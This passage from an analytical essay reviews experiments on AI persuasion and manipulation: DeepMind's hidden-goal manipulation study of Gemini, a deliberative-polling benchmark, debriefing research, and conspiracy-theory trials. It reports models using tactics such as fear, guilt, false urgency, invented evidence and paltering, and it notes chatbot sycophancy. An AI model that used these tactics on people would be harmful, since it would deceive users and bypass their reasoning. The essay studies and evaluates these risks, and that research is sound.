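People also have more opportunities to resist persuasion when a decision is serious. Liu and colleagues banned web searches during the quiz, and Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books. These restrictions made sense because both teams wanted to measure the effect of the conversation alone, but somebody who is about to invest their savings can look up the company. They may also wait a few days, talk to their family or have to explain a large transfer to their bank. Participants in these experiments decided alone within minutes of the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the Save the Children group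 a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect on donations.

The shopping result may be a better guide to expensive purchases than the donation result is to large gifts. A person who has already decided to take out a mortgage only needs persuading to choose a particular lender. If the offers look similar and are hard to compare, a chatbot could recommend the sponsor's and describe the others without enthusiasm, much as it did with books. The customer could then lose thousands of pounds through a choice that felt almost as minor as picking a novel, although customers would probably check a mortgage more carefully.

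A persuader can also divide a large request into small ones. A fraudster may ask for only a little more at each step. Asking for increasingly specific commitments worked well for petitions, but no ethics board would let researchers test whether the same strategy can lead someone who signs a petition to hand over their savings.

Researchers could still make small stakes more realistic. Participants could earn the bonus through an hour's work, so that it felt more like their own money, and have a day to look things up before deciding. Researchers could randomly vary the work requirement, the time to decide and the size of the bonus to see how quickly the persuasive effect shrinks. This would cost more than an ordinary survey experiment, but participants would still risk no more than their bonus.

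## Telling manipulation apart from persuasion

A donation or a signature shows that a persuader succeeded, but not how. Someone may give a pound because a chatbot explained what the charity does with it, or because the chatbot made them feel guilty, and the recorded donation would be the same either way. To study manipulation, researchers first have to decide what makes influence objectionable.

### Process and outcome

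In a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation by how it influences people. A persuader who offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and is open about the aim, leaves the other person free to examine the case and reject it. A manipulator deliberately bypasses that person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. By this definition, manipulation wrongs people even if it fails or benefits them.

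Manipulation can also be defined by its outcome, so that influence counts as manipulation only if it leaves people worse off. The European Union's AI Act comes close to this definition. Akbulut and colleagues point out that it bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

The process and outcome definitions of manipulation can classify the same conversation differently. Suppose a chatbot has instructions to get Maria to take the blood-pressure tablets her doctor prescribed, and it falsely tells her that half of all patients who stop taking them die within a year. Maria is frightened, takes the tablets and avoids a stroke. The chatbot manipulated her according to the process definition, but not according to the outcome definition. The reverse is true if another chatbot gives Tom accurate and balanced information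 about a risky fund, and he invests in it and loses his savings.

DeepMind's announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), avoids such cases. It contrasts an AI that gives someone facts for a good healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push them into a harmful one, and both definitions classify these examples the same way. But it then describes harmful manipulation as tricking people into making harmful choices, which requires both a bad process and a bad outcome. Maria's chatbot would count as manipulative under the paper's definition but not the announcement's.

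Under either definition, a change in attitude isn't enough to show whether someone was manipulated. Two people may each raise their support for police use of facial recognition by 10 points, one after learning how it helps to find missing children and the other after hearing about an invented crime wave. The ratings don't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to examine or control what the persuader said. The ratings also don't show whether either person is worse off. And the persuader may have tried and failed to manipulate someone whose rating stayed the same.

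### Google DeepMind's experiment

Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured the process and the outcome separately. They ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries, with 3,749 participants in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India (10,101 in total). They randomly assigned participants to one of three groups of roughly equal size:

- **Explicit instruction:** participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics.
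- **Hidden goal only:** the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- **Cards:** participants turned over information cards that favoured one side, and did not talk to an AI.

Participants either talked to the model for at least five turns or read the cards, and gave a 0–100 rating before and after. The policy questions were real, such as whether the US should require some recipients of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, to work or study. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but can leave people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

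Depending on the study, participants could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, invest an extra bonus in their chosen strategy, or trade some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. In the finance and health studies, they could also ask to speak to an adviser.

An ethics committee inside Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, so these decisions had no consequences outside the experiment, unlike decisions about the real petitions in the study by Hackenburg's team. But this meant deceiving people. The researchers told participants in the policy studies that local non-profits were partners in the research, and did not let them leave the browser window to check. At the end, everyone watched a debriefing video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz to check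 their understanding. The paper gives much less detail about what participants knew when they consented.

The researchers kept the stakes low because they consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so the study can't test directly for the "significant harm" that the AI Act requires.

### How many people changed sides

The study reports odds ratios instead of average shifts. One measure counts how many of the people who initially leaned away from the side the model or the cards favoured then crossed the midpoint of the scale. The table gives the share who crossed, calculated from the counts in Akbulut and colleagues' appendix.

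| Subject | Explicit instruction | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

The other measure covers people who started out neutral or leaning towards the favoured side. It counts those who moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. In finance, the odds of such a move were 4.8 times as high with the explicitly instructed model as with the cards. In health, the odds were almost the same with both, and lower with the model that had only a hidden goal.

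Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. That is true relative to the cards, but the cards worked much better in health than in finance. They strengthened the preferences of 58% of people in health and 17% in finance, while the explicitly instructed model did so for 59% and 49%. The model's success rate on this measure was therefore higher in health, and much of its large lead in finance is due to the cards working poorly there.

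The researchers suggest this may be because the finance cards summarised analysts' views, while the health cards contained invented reviews from a supposed focus group, such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!" Made-up testimonials are not a neutral comparison, and they might themselves count as manipulation under a process definition. The model may also have done badly in health because of its safeguards. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there than in the other two subjects.

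The effects on decisions were smaller. About 40% of people signed a petition for the model's side after the explicit instruction and 39% without it, compared with 34% after the cards. Participants were offered only the petition that matched their final opinion, so part of this gap probably just reflects the change in opinions. The model also made people more likely to invest their extra bonus, but had no significant effect on donations or on either health decision.

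Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. UK and US participants differed significantly from each other in five of 12. (The main text says 14, but the appendix lists only 12.) These comparisons combined people who had talked to the AI with people who had read cards, so they show that participants in India changed their minds and acted at different rates, but not that the AI had a larger or smaller effect on them.

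### Propensity and efficacy

Akbulut and colleagues define a model's propensity as how often it uses manipulative tactics, and its efficacy as how successfully it changes beliefs or behaviour. Kowal and colleagues also measured propensity, but they counted every persuasion attempt, whether manipulative or not.

To measure propensity, another language model searched Gemini's replies in the policy studies for eight tactics:

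- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- blaming or maligning a group
- making people doubt the sources around them
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one of these appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal.

The tactics were more than three times as common with the explicit instruction, but in public policy none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two AI groups. Across all subjects, three of the 12 outcomes differed significantly, one in finance and two in health, and all three favoured the explicit instruction. The researchers did not publish tactic counts for finance or health, so only the policy studies allow a direct comparison of propensity with efficacy.

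Manipulation may still add something. Among people who initially disagreed about a policy, 49% changed sides with the explicit instruction and 46% without it. Given the group sizes, the true effect of the instruction could plausibly range from about 3 points lower to 9 points higher. The explicit instruction also did at least as well in all 12 comparisons, which suggests that it helped a little.

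It may not have helped more because a reply that tries to frighten someone has less room for facts, and the instruction to use facts worked best in the Levers study. Some tactics may also put people off. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning a group and casting doubt on sources were associated with more. (They revised these results after finding a data-filtering error.) But these are only correlations, and a model may use fear when a participant is already resisting, which would make fear seem ineffective even if it had worked as well as anything could.

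The tactics are also hard to count. The judging model classified about 95% of clear examples correctly, but only 57% of difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably too large for such errors to explain, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

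A more basic problem with the comparison is that the model hid its goal in both AI groups, while Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion requires transparent goals. By that standard, none of the conversations was rational persuasion, even those without any of the eight tactics. The experiment therefore compares two forms of hidden advocacy, one with more crude tactics than the other. To compare manipulation with honest persuasion, researchers would need another group in which the model states which side it is arguing for and uses only accurate arguments.

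Participants' own impressions would not have revealed the difference. In the policy studies, they rated the model's balance on a scale from 1 to 5. The model instructed to manipulate scored 3.5, and the other scored 3.7.

Propensity tests don't require human participants, so they would be very useful to developers if they predicted efficacy. But simulated participants may distort propensity as well. In conversations with them, the model used the tactics in 64.5% of replies with the explicit instruction and 22.3% without it, more than twice the rates with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think simulated participants behaved differently from real ones. They also note that they could prompt the model to be more adversarial in simulations than would be acceptable with people, which may explain some of the gap. When they told the model only to help the simulated person decide, the rate was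 1.9%.

### Comparing chatbots with citizens' deliberation

Researchers can also start from a process that most people consider legitimate and check whether an AI changes opinions in a similar way. Hewitt and colleagues chose deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, then poll them again.

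DeliberationBench uses 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots, taken from four such polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change of opinion in the poll with the change among people who had discussed the topic with a chatbot that was not instructed to persuade them. For instance, if deliberation increased support for nuclear power and reduced support for cash grants, a model whose conversations had the same effects would do well.

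The two sets of changes were positively related for proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01) and about American politics (p = 0.02). People who had chatted about travel showed no significant relationship, but that group was only a third as large as the other, so a relationship would have been harder to detect.

The chatbots did not reproduce one important effect of deliberation. On average, the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer on a scale from 0 to 10, while the chatbots left the gap almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because chatbots agree with their users too readily. Another possible reason is that people talking alone with a chatbot don't meet anyone from the other party.

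Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because people can accept it without agreeing on which opinions are right. But it compares only the resulting opinions, so a model that increased support for nuclear power by inventing stories about blackouts could score as well as one that explained how reactors work. The researchers acknowledge that chatbots may change minds quite differently from deliberation, and they advise against training models to match the polls.

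### Advisers who are sometimes wrong

The standard in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* is whether an adviser's influence depends on its accuracy. People answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. The first experiment's consent form told participants that the study involved some deception and that they would receive a full explanation afterwards.

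When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate adviser 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the inaccurate adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, so being accurate no longer made an adviser more persuasive.

The experiment varied the advisers' accuracy, not their motives. Still, an adviser that is right half the time is somewhat like a salesperson who gives sound advice except when a commission is at stake. The results suggest that customers could learn to distrust such a salesperson if they soon found out which advice had been bad, but people who buy a pension may not find out for decades.

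### Whose idea of legitimate influence?

One objection to all three studies is that each assumes a disputed view of what counts as legitimate influence. One tactic Akbulut and colleagues treat as manipulative is making people doubt information from other people, institutions or the media. A chatbot that truthfully explains why a conspiracy website is unreliable could fit that description. People who trust mainstream newspapers and people who don't will also disagree about when such doubts are justified. Appeals to fear count as manipulative only if the danger is exaggerated or invented, so an accurate warning about smoking is acceptable, but the judge has to know how great the danger is.

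Hewitt and colleagues raise similar objections to their own standard. The organisers of a deliberative poll have to choose what goes into the briefing material, and no choice is completely neutral. The method comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. A chatbot may also give people information that the citizens and their experts missed, and it would then score worse on the benchmark because it had informed people better. Accuracy seems a less controversial standard, but it works only for questions with a known answer, which excludes most political disputes.

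The objection shows that no score can settle what counts as manipulation, but the measurements still have value. Researchers need some standard to interpret a change of opinion, and people who disagree about appeals to guilt or fear can still agree that it is wrong to invent an emergency to get someone's money. The greater danger is that a developer picks whichever standard makes its model look best. Researchers can reduce this danger by registering their standard in advance and reporting results under more than one.

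Researchers could also let participants judge for themselves. As in the book-shopping experiment, they could reveal the hidden goal and the tactics afterwards and ask participants whether they still stand by their decision. This avoids imposing a standard on participants, although some may defend a decision out of pride or still believe something false.

### How developers use the results

Google DeepMind tests its models for manipulation under its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for severe risks. Version 3.0, from September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company had developed new evaluations for manipulation, some with human participants.

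Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a high threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, so that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. DeepMind calls this level exploratory and says that it may change substantially. Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm in some areas, but not for manipulation.

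DeepMind uses an earlier alert threshold to flag models that may reach the full threshold before their next assessment. It analyzes flagged models more closely and prepares a response plan. If a model reaches the full threshold, DeepMind may release it to the public only after an internal body has reviewed the safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The company recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of such a model. It reasons that manipulation would do harm relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, so the benefits of stricter security would not outweigh the harm to innovation.

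The threshold has no number to compare with an odds ratio. DeepMind measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI, which may be why Akbulut and colleagues used cards instead of a neutral chat. But their results depended heavily on how persuasive the cards were. Someone at DeepMind still has to judge whether a large effect on a choice between two imaginary funds counts as a substantial effect in a high-stakes context.

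Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) lists harmful manipulation among four areas of severe risk. The study by Akbulut and colleagues explains the methods behind the manipulation results that DeepMind released with that model, and adds tactic counts and detailed results by subject and country. These details matter because DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation concerns misuse. Explicitly telling the model to use manipulative tactics imitates someone who sets out to manipulate people, while giving it only a hidden goal is closer to a business telling its chatbot what to promote. In the policy studies, the model given only a hidden goal was nearly as persuasive as the one told to manipulate, so safeguards that only block requests for manipulative tactics would leave much of the influence intact.

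OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework when it revised the framework in April 2025. It had rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness under the framework in 2024. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Such rules can forbid a campaign from using a chatbot to win votes, but they don't require OpenAI to measure before each release how well the chatbot would do it.

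## Debriefing, correction and how long effects last

Researchers who let a model mislead participants have to correct the deception before the participants leave, but telling people that they were misled may not undo the effect. Suppose a chatbot tells Leila that crime doubled in a city that closed its centre to cars, and her support for closing her own city's centre falls from 60 to 45. The researchers then explain that the chatbot invented the figure, and she believes them. Her support would return to 60 if this undid the whole effect, but it may rise only to 52, perhaps because the figure made her think about dark, empty streets and she still finds that thought convincing.

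Researchers can find out whether a debriefing worked only by asking participants for another rating afterward. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* that few researchers have done so and that there is little evidence on whether debriefings work.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

People can keep believing false information after a debriefing tells them it was false. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with a total of 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. They gave participants an unfamiliar task, told them falsely that they had done well or badly, and then explained that they had chosen the results at random beforehand. Participants still tended to judge their own ability by the false result. In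 the second experiment, observers who had watched the task and overheard the debriefing also tended to judge the participants by it, so hurt pride can't be the whole explanation.

Ross and colleagues called this kind of explanation an "outcome" debriefing. They also tried a "process" debriefing, in which they discussed how a first impression can outlast the evidence for it. This generally removed people's false beliefs about themselves. The College of St. Scholastica similarly requires researchers to teach participants about how false beliefs survive.

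In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Anderson, Lepper and Ross tested whether beliefs about the world persist after the evidence for them is discredited. Participants read two case studies suggesting that people who take risks make either better or worse firefighters, and some wrote down why this might be so. The researchers then revealed that the cases were fictitious. Participants tended to keep their beliefs, and the researchers concluded that explanations help to sustain them. Someone who has worked out why a cautious firefighter might save more lives still has that reason after learning that the case study was invented. A conversation with a chatbot may have the same effect, because participants explain and defend their thoughts in their own words.

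Memories can be even harder to remove than beliefs. *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) describes a study in which researchers led people to remember a childhood balloon ride that never happened. After the debriefing, more than half of those who had formed the memory gave it up, but 38% still pictured a ride they no longer believed had happened.

### What makes a debriefing work

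Greenspan and Loftus tested debriefing with a short video of a theft. In their first study, 373 students answered questions about the video, some of which falsely implied that a woman's grey jacket was red or that the thief had taken a camera instead of a wallet. About a week later, some students still gave the false answers even though a research assistant had debriefed them in person. In a second study with 439 people, the effect disappeared when the debriefing named and described the false details.

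To test debriefing on political subjects, Clayton and colleagues repeated two well-known misinformation experiments with 1,827 people and randomly varied whether the debriefing came before or after the final questions. Among people not yet debriefed, false claims about COVID-19 vaccines raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with neutral content. Among people who had already read a standard debriefing, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher. The 5.9-point difference was not statistically significant, so the debriefing may have helped a little or not at all, but it clearly left some of the effect in place. Standard debriefings worked more consistently for non-political myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

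The team then tried debriefing people sooner, but this worked only for Democrats. A more thorough version, given straight after the outcome questions, presented a detailed fact-check and required participants to tick a box affirming that they had seen false information for the purpose of research. In two experiments with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this version raised the accuracy of participants' beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no detectable effect.

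Clayton and colleagues tested these steps together, so it's unclear which mattered most. People who have just ticked a box saying a claim is false may also feel obliged to rate it as false, and the researchers ask whether the change is sincere and lasting. The correction also has to be right. One version stated that there was no evidence that COVID-19 had been created in a Chinese laboratory. The origin of the virus is still disputed, and a correction that goes further than the evidence can mislead people.

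Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, waited a week before measuring again. In May 2020, readers of an Irish news website saw two of four invented stories about COVID-19. One claimed that the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked for Cambridge Analytica, a company notorious for misusing Facebook data. Immediately afterwards, the researchers showed the readers the invented stories again, admitted making them up, and added true information on each subject.

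The 1,547 people in the follow-up rated the invented stories as less truthful than in the original study (21 out of 100, down from 29). They also rated the stories they had seen before slightly lower than those new to them. But they were more likely to say they remembered the repeated stories from somewhere other than the study. Of those who had already seen a story about vaccine complications, 7% said this, compared with 2% of those who had not. Even after a second debriefing, 22% still believed the story about the contact-tracing app.

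These results look better than those for standard debriefings, probably because Greene and Murphy corrected each story individually. However, their participants had chosen to return to a study that they knew had fooled them, so they had good reason to distrust anything else in it. The researchers also chose not to leave a comparison group uncorrected during a pandemic, so they can't tell how much of the improvement was due to ordinary forgetting.

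Other studies of false memories also suggest that debriefing can work. In *Fool Me Twice*, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020) recontacted participants six months after showing them invented news and correcting it. Greene and Murphy report that these people were less likely than first-time participants to "remember" the corrected stories or to form false memories of new ones. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes a successful debriefing even after a study that had given people detailed false memories.

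Naming the specific falsehood therefore seems to matter a lot, yet Greene and Murphy cite a review in which fewer than a quarter of recent misinformation papers reported doing so. Naming it is harder when participants talk to a chatbot. Researchers who show everyone the same invented article can write one correction in advance, but a language model may invent different evidence for each participant, so researchers can't know what to correct until the conversation is over.

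### Talking people into a conspiracy theory and out again

Costello and colleagues dealt with this problem in their 2026 experiments by following the first AI conversation with a second that corrected it. Across four experiments, 3,996 American adults each talked with a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The consent page warned that some information in the study might not be accurate, and the researchers did not hide that the persuader was an AI. An MIT committee judged the experiments exempt, as it had the team's earlier work on reducing conspiracy beliefs, although this time the model tried to convince half of the participants of something that was probably false.

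The 1,092 participants in the first experiment talked to a version of GPT-4o whose makers had removed nearly all its safeguards through additional training. The model was allowed to invent evidence. After a conversation that typically lasted about five minutes, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 among people who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.1 points among those who heard the case against it. The sizes of these two changes did not differ significantly, so the truth had no clear advantage on average.

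Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then went through a correction:

1. They read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood they had probably been exposed to false claims.
2. They chatted with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and instructions to identify and rebut each false claim in it.
3. They rated the theory a third time.

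The correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The paper gives the example of a participant in the second experiment who thought that the government might be spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. This person's confidence in the idea rose from 49 to 99 during the first conversation and fell to 10 after the correction.

People probably ended below their starting point because the second conversation argued against the theory as well as retracting the first, and such arguments had also lowered belief in the other group. Belief averaged about 55 at the start. It ended at about 43 among participants who heard only the case against their theory, and at about 49 among those who were misled and then corrected. The 6-point gap could mean that the false claims still had some effect, or that the correction was a weaker argument than a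 full conversation against the theory. By the usual ethical standard, which compares people with how they arrived, the average participant left better off. But some participants may still have ended above their starting point, and a board could ask researchers to report how many did.

The correction was also limited to the conspiracy theory that had been discussed. In exploratory analyses, Costello and colleagues found that arguing for one conspiracy theory raised belief in others that the conversation had not mentioned. They measured these other beliefs before and after the first conversation, but not after the correction, so it is unknown whether the correction reduced them too.

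Trust in AI also rose, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for a theory and by 0.37 among the rest. That may have made the correction more effective, since people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction it argued. A human researcher who has just admitted to deceiving people may find it harder to correct their beliefs. Greenspan and Loftus note that participants may suspect the debriefing is another trick.

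### Requiring the model to tell the truth

Costello and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm, since correction comes only after it. Their second experiment used the standard version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, but this version argued for the theories just as readily as the altered one. In the third, they told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they tested newer models with their normal safeguards and again allowed the models to invent evidence.

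| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

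Instructing the model to be truthful cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds but barely changed its ability to argue against them. The researchers recruited separate samples for the two experiments, and participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average, but age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed.

Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, which it achieved by paltering, or choosing true facts that point to a false conclusion. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, and leave the listener to conclude that airliner trails are chemicals too.

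Paltering, or misleading someone with true claims, is a problem for debriefing because there are no false claims to rebut. Researchers would have to supply the context that the model left out, which is harder to automate than fact-checking individual claims.

The table also shows that more false claims don't always mean more persuasion. Of the three newer models, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most. It argued for the theory in 97% of conversations, even though Kowal and colleagues found in February 2026 that recent Claude models hardly ever complied on extreme topics. Developers apparently don't treat ordinary conspiracy theories as the same kind of danger.

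GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from the other models in the fourth experiment. When told to promote a theory, it tried to in only 21% of conversations, refused openly in 16% and argued against the theory in 63%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average, and only 4% of the model's claims were false. A developer can therefore build a leading model that resists this kind of misuse, at least when the user states the purpose as openly as the researchers did here. Somebody who hid the purpose, or asked only for true but misleading facts, might have more success.

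### Imaginary posts

Costello and colleagues also wanted to know whether people who had been talked into a theory would spread it. Letting them post on real social media would have been unethical, because a debriefing can't reach the strangers who have read the post. In the fourth experiment, participants therefore imagined posting in public, wrote the post, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it, both before and after the conversation.

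When the model had argued against the theory, the share of people who would probably publish a post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. When the model had argued for the theory, the share who would publish a post in favour rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, that share fell by 20.8 points.

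The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, since spreading something false can damage their reputation. But an imaginary post has no readers, so it can't damage anyone's reputation. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that stated intentions to share predict real sharing fairly well. Even so, many participants may have imagined posting as someone with a reputation to protect, and people who post anonymously have less to lose. A conspiracy theory can also spread widely when only a few believers post about it often.

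Writing the post may also have made participants' views harder to correct. Anderson's firefighter study suggests that people hold on to a belief more firmly once they have explained it, and many participants had just put their new view into words. The correction still reversed the effect, which makes the result somewhat more impressive.

### Whether people notice false claims

Debriefing is important partly because participants seem largely unable to tell when a persuader is making things up. In their 2026 comparison of AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up" and compared the answers with a fact-check of the conversation. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling of being lied to was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for only about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. Inaccurate claims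 were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

Software did the fact-checking, and its mistakes would make the correlation look weaker than it is. But even if the true correlation were three or four times as large, participants' suspicions would still be a very poor guide to whether they had heard false claims.

In the first conspiracy experiment, participants likewise rated the model as about equally unbiased whichever side it took, although 27% of its claims for the theories were false, compared with 12% of its claims against them. They also rated its arguments for the theories as slightly stronger. However, when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, keeping only conversations in which the model had followed its instructions, people thought somewhat better of the models that argued against the theories. People don't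 reliably notice being misled, though they don't seem to prefer it.

In the earlier experiment with advisers who were sometimes wrong, people learned to distrust a bad adviser when they saw the right answer after each question. Participants in a ten-minute chat about tax policy or chemtrails get no such feedback, so researchers can't rely on them to ask about claims that bothered them. Researchers have to check the transcript themselves, or have software check it, and correct any false claims even if the participant noticed nothing wrong. They also need a way to reach anyone who closes the browser halfway through and misses the correction.

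### What an immediate correction can't show

Participants in the conspiracy experiments gave their last rating straight after the correction. By then they had confirmed in writing that they had probably heard false claims, and a model had just spent several minutes rebutting those claims, so they almost certainly knew which answer the researchers wanted. Some of the drop in ratings may therefore be a demand effect.

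People might also remember a claim but forget the correction that came with it, which Greene and Murphy call a "sleeper effect". They looked for this a week after their debriefing and found no sign that people who had seen a false story were more inclined to act on it. But their participants had read two short news items, while Costello's had talked with a model that answered their questions about a theory that already interested them.

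Researchers could test this by contacting the corrected participants again after a month or two and asking for a fourth rating. If the false belief had returned, they would learn that one correction is not enough, and they could correct it again so that no one was left misled.

It's less clear how well the correction would work outside a study. These participants got a rebuttal within minutes, tailored to exactly what they had heard, and they had to complete it before they could finish. Someone misled by a covert campaign may never learn of it. A fact-check might reach them weeks later, or not at all, and its author would have to guess which claims they had heard. The experiments show that a freshly formed conspiracy belief can be reversed under nearly ideal conditions, but few people will encounter those conditions outside a study.

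The duty to correct participants also limits what researchers can learn about how long the false belief would last. To find out, they would have to leave some people uncorrected for weeks or months, and those people might share the theory or act on it in the meantime. Greenspan and Loftus could leave a group uncorrected for a week because a false belief about a jacket harms nobody. Once Costello's participants had been corrected, any later rating would have measured how well the correction lasted, not the lie. So nearly everything known about how long AI persuasion lasts comes from claims that researchers were allowed to leave uncorrected.

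### From one month to ten

For such claims, researchers can measure how long the effect lasts by asking participants again later. A month after the first study in their Levers research, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people who had discussed British policy with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. In the 2024 study on reducing conspiracy beliefs, the reduction had not faded after two months.

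In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues carried out the longest follow-up so far, after their comparison of AI with human experts. In the three studies of political attitudes, 2,782 of the 4,055 participants rated the same policies again 5 to 10 months (median 10) after their conversations. The table compares the effects for the same conversations at both times.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
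|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

At follow-up, the AI's persuasive effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans' (0.5 to 2.4), but its lead had been more than three times as large at first. People who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, so unequal dropout probably doesn't explain the difference.

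The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 39% of it survived each month, roughly the share that the Levers study found after one month, only 0.39¹⁰ ≈ 0.00008 of it would remain after ten months. An effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point. About 15% of the AI's effect actually remained, and even the bottom of the confidence interval corresponds to 3%. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and mostly different issues. But it suggests either that most people drift back within weeks while a minority keep at least some of their new opinion, or that everybody keeps a little of it, since both could produce the same average.

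Persuasion on policy issues fades faster than changes in conspiracy beliefs, possibly because people regularly hear arguments about tax or immigration from both sides, which gradually pull them back towards their earlier views. Somebody who has given up a theory about the moon landing may not hear it defended again for months. The 2024 study also replaced false beliefs with accurate information, which may remain convincing for longer than one side's case on a policy when the other side also has good arguments.

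If the first explanation is right, how long a false belief lasts will depend on whether the people around someone share it. A person who is talked into a conspiracy theory and then joins a forum full of believers will hear it confirmed every day, while someone whose friends laugh at it may drop it within a week. We can't tell which is more typical from either the 15% after ten months or the lasting reduction after two months.

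In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how people used a second £1 bonus about four and a half months later. People who had talked to the AI gave an estimated 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0), compared with 14.7 pence more at first. A small lasting difference is possible, but most of the original difference had gone.

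Persuasion that wears off within weeks can still have permanent results if it leads someone to donate to a charity, sign something, buy something or vote before then. The fading of attitudes is therefore more reassuring about slow changes in public opinion than about fraud or the last days of an election campaign.

These follow-ups all measured how much of an effect remained after the experiment ended, but many people talk to chatbots every day. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen an effect. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of persuasive conversations, is a step towards this. Its participants discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation with one of four models, and kept to the same topic for four weeks. Researchers who want to repeat conversations containing false claims would have to either correct participants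 after each session, which would spoil the experiment, or let the falsehoods build up for a month. They would probably also lose the exemption for brief interventions.

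## From laboratory effects to real manipulation risk

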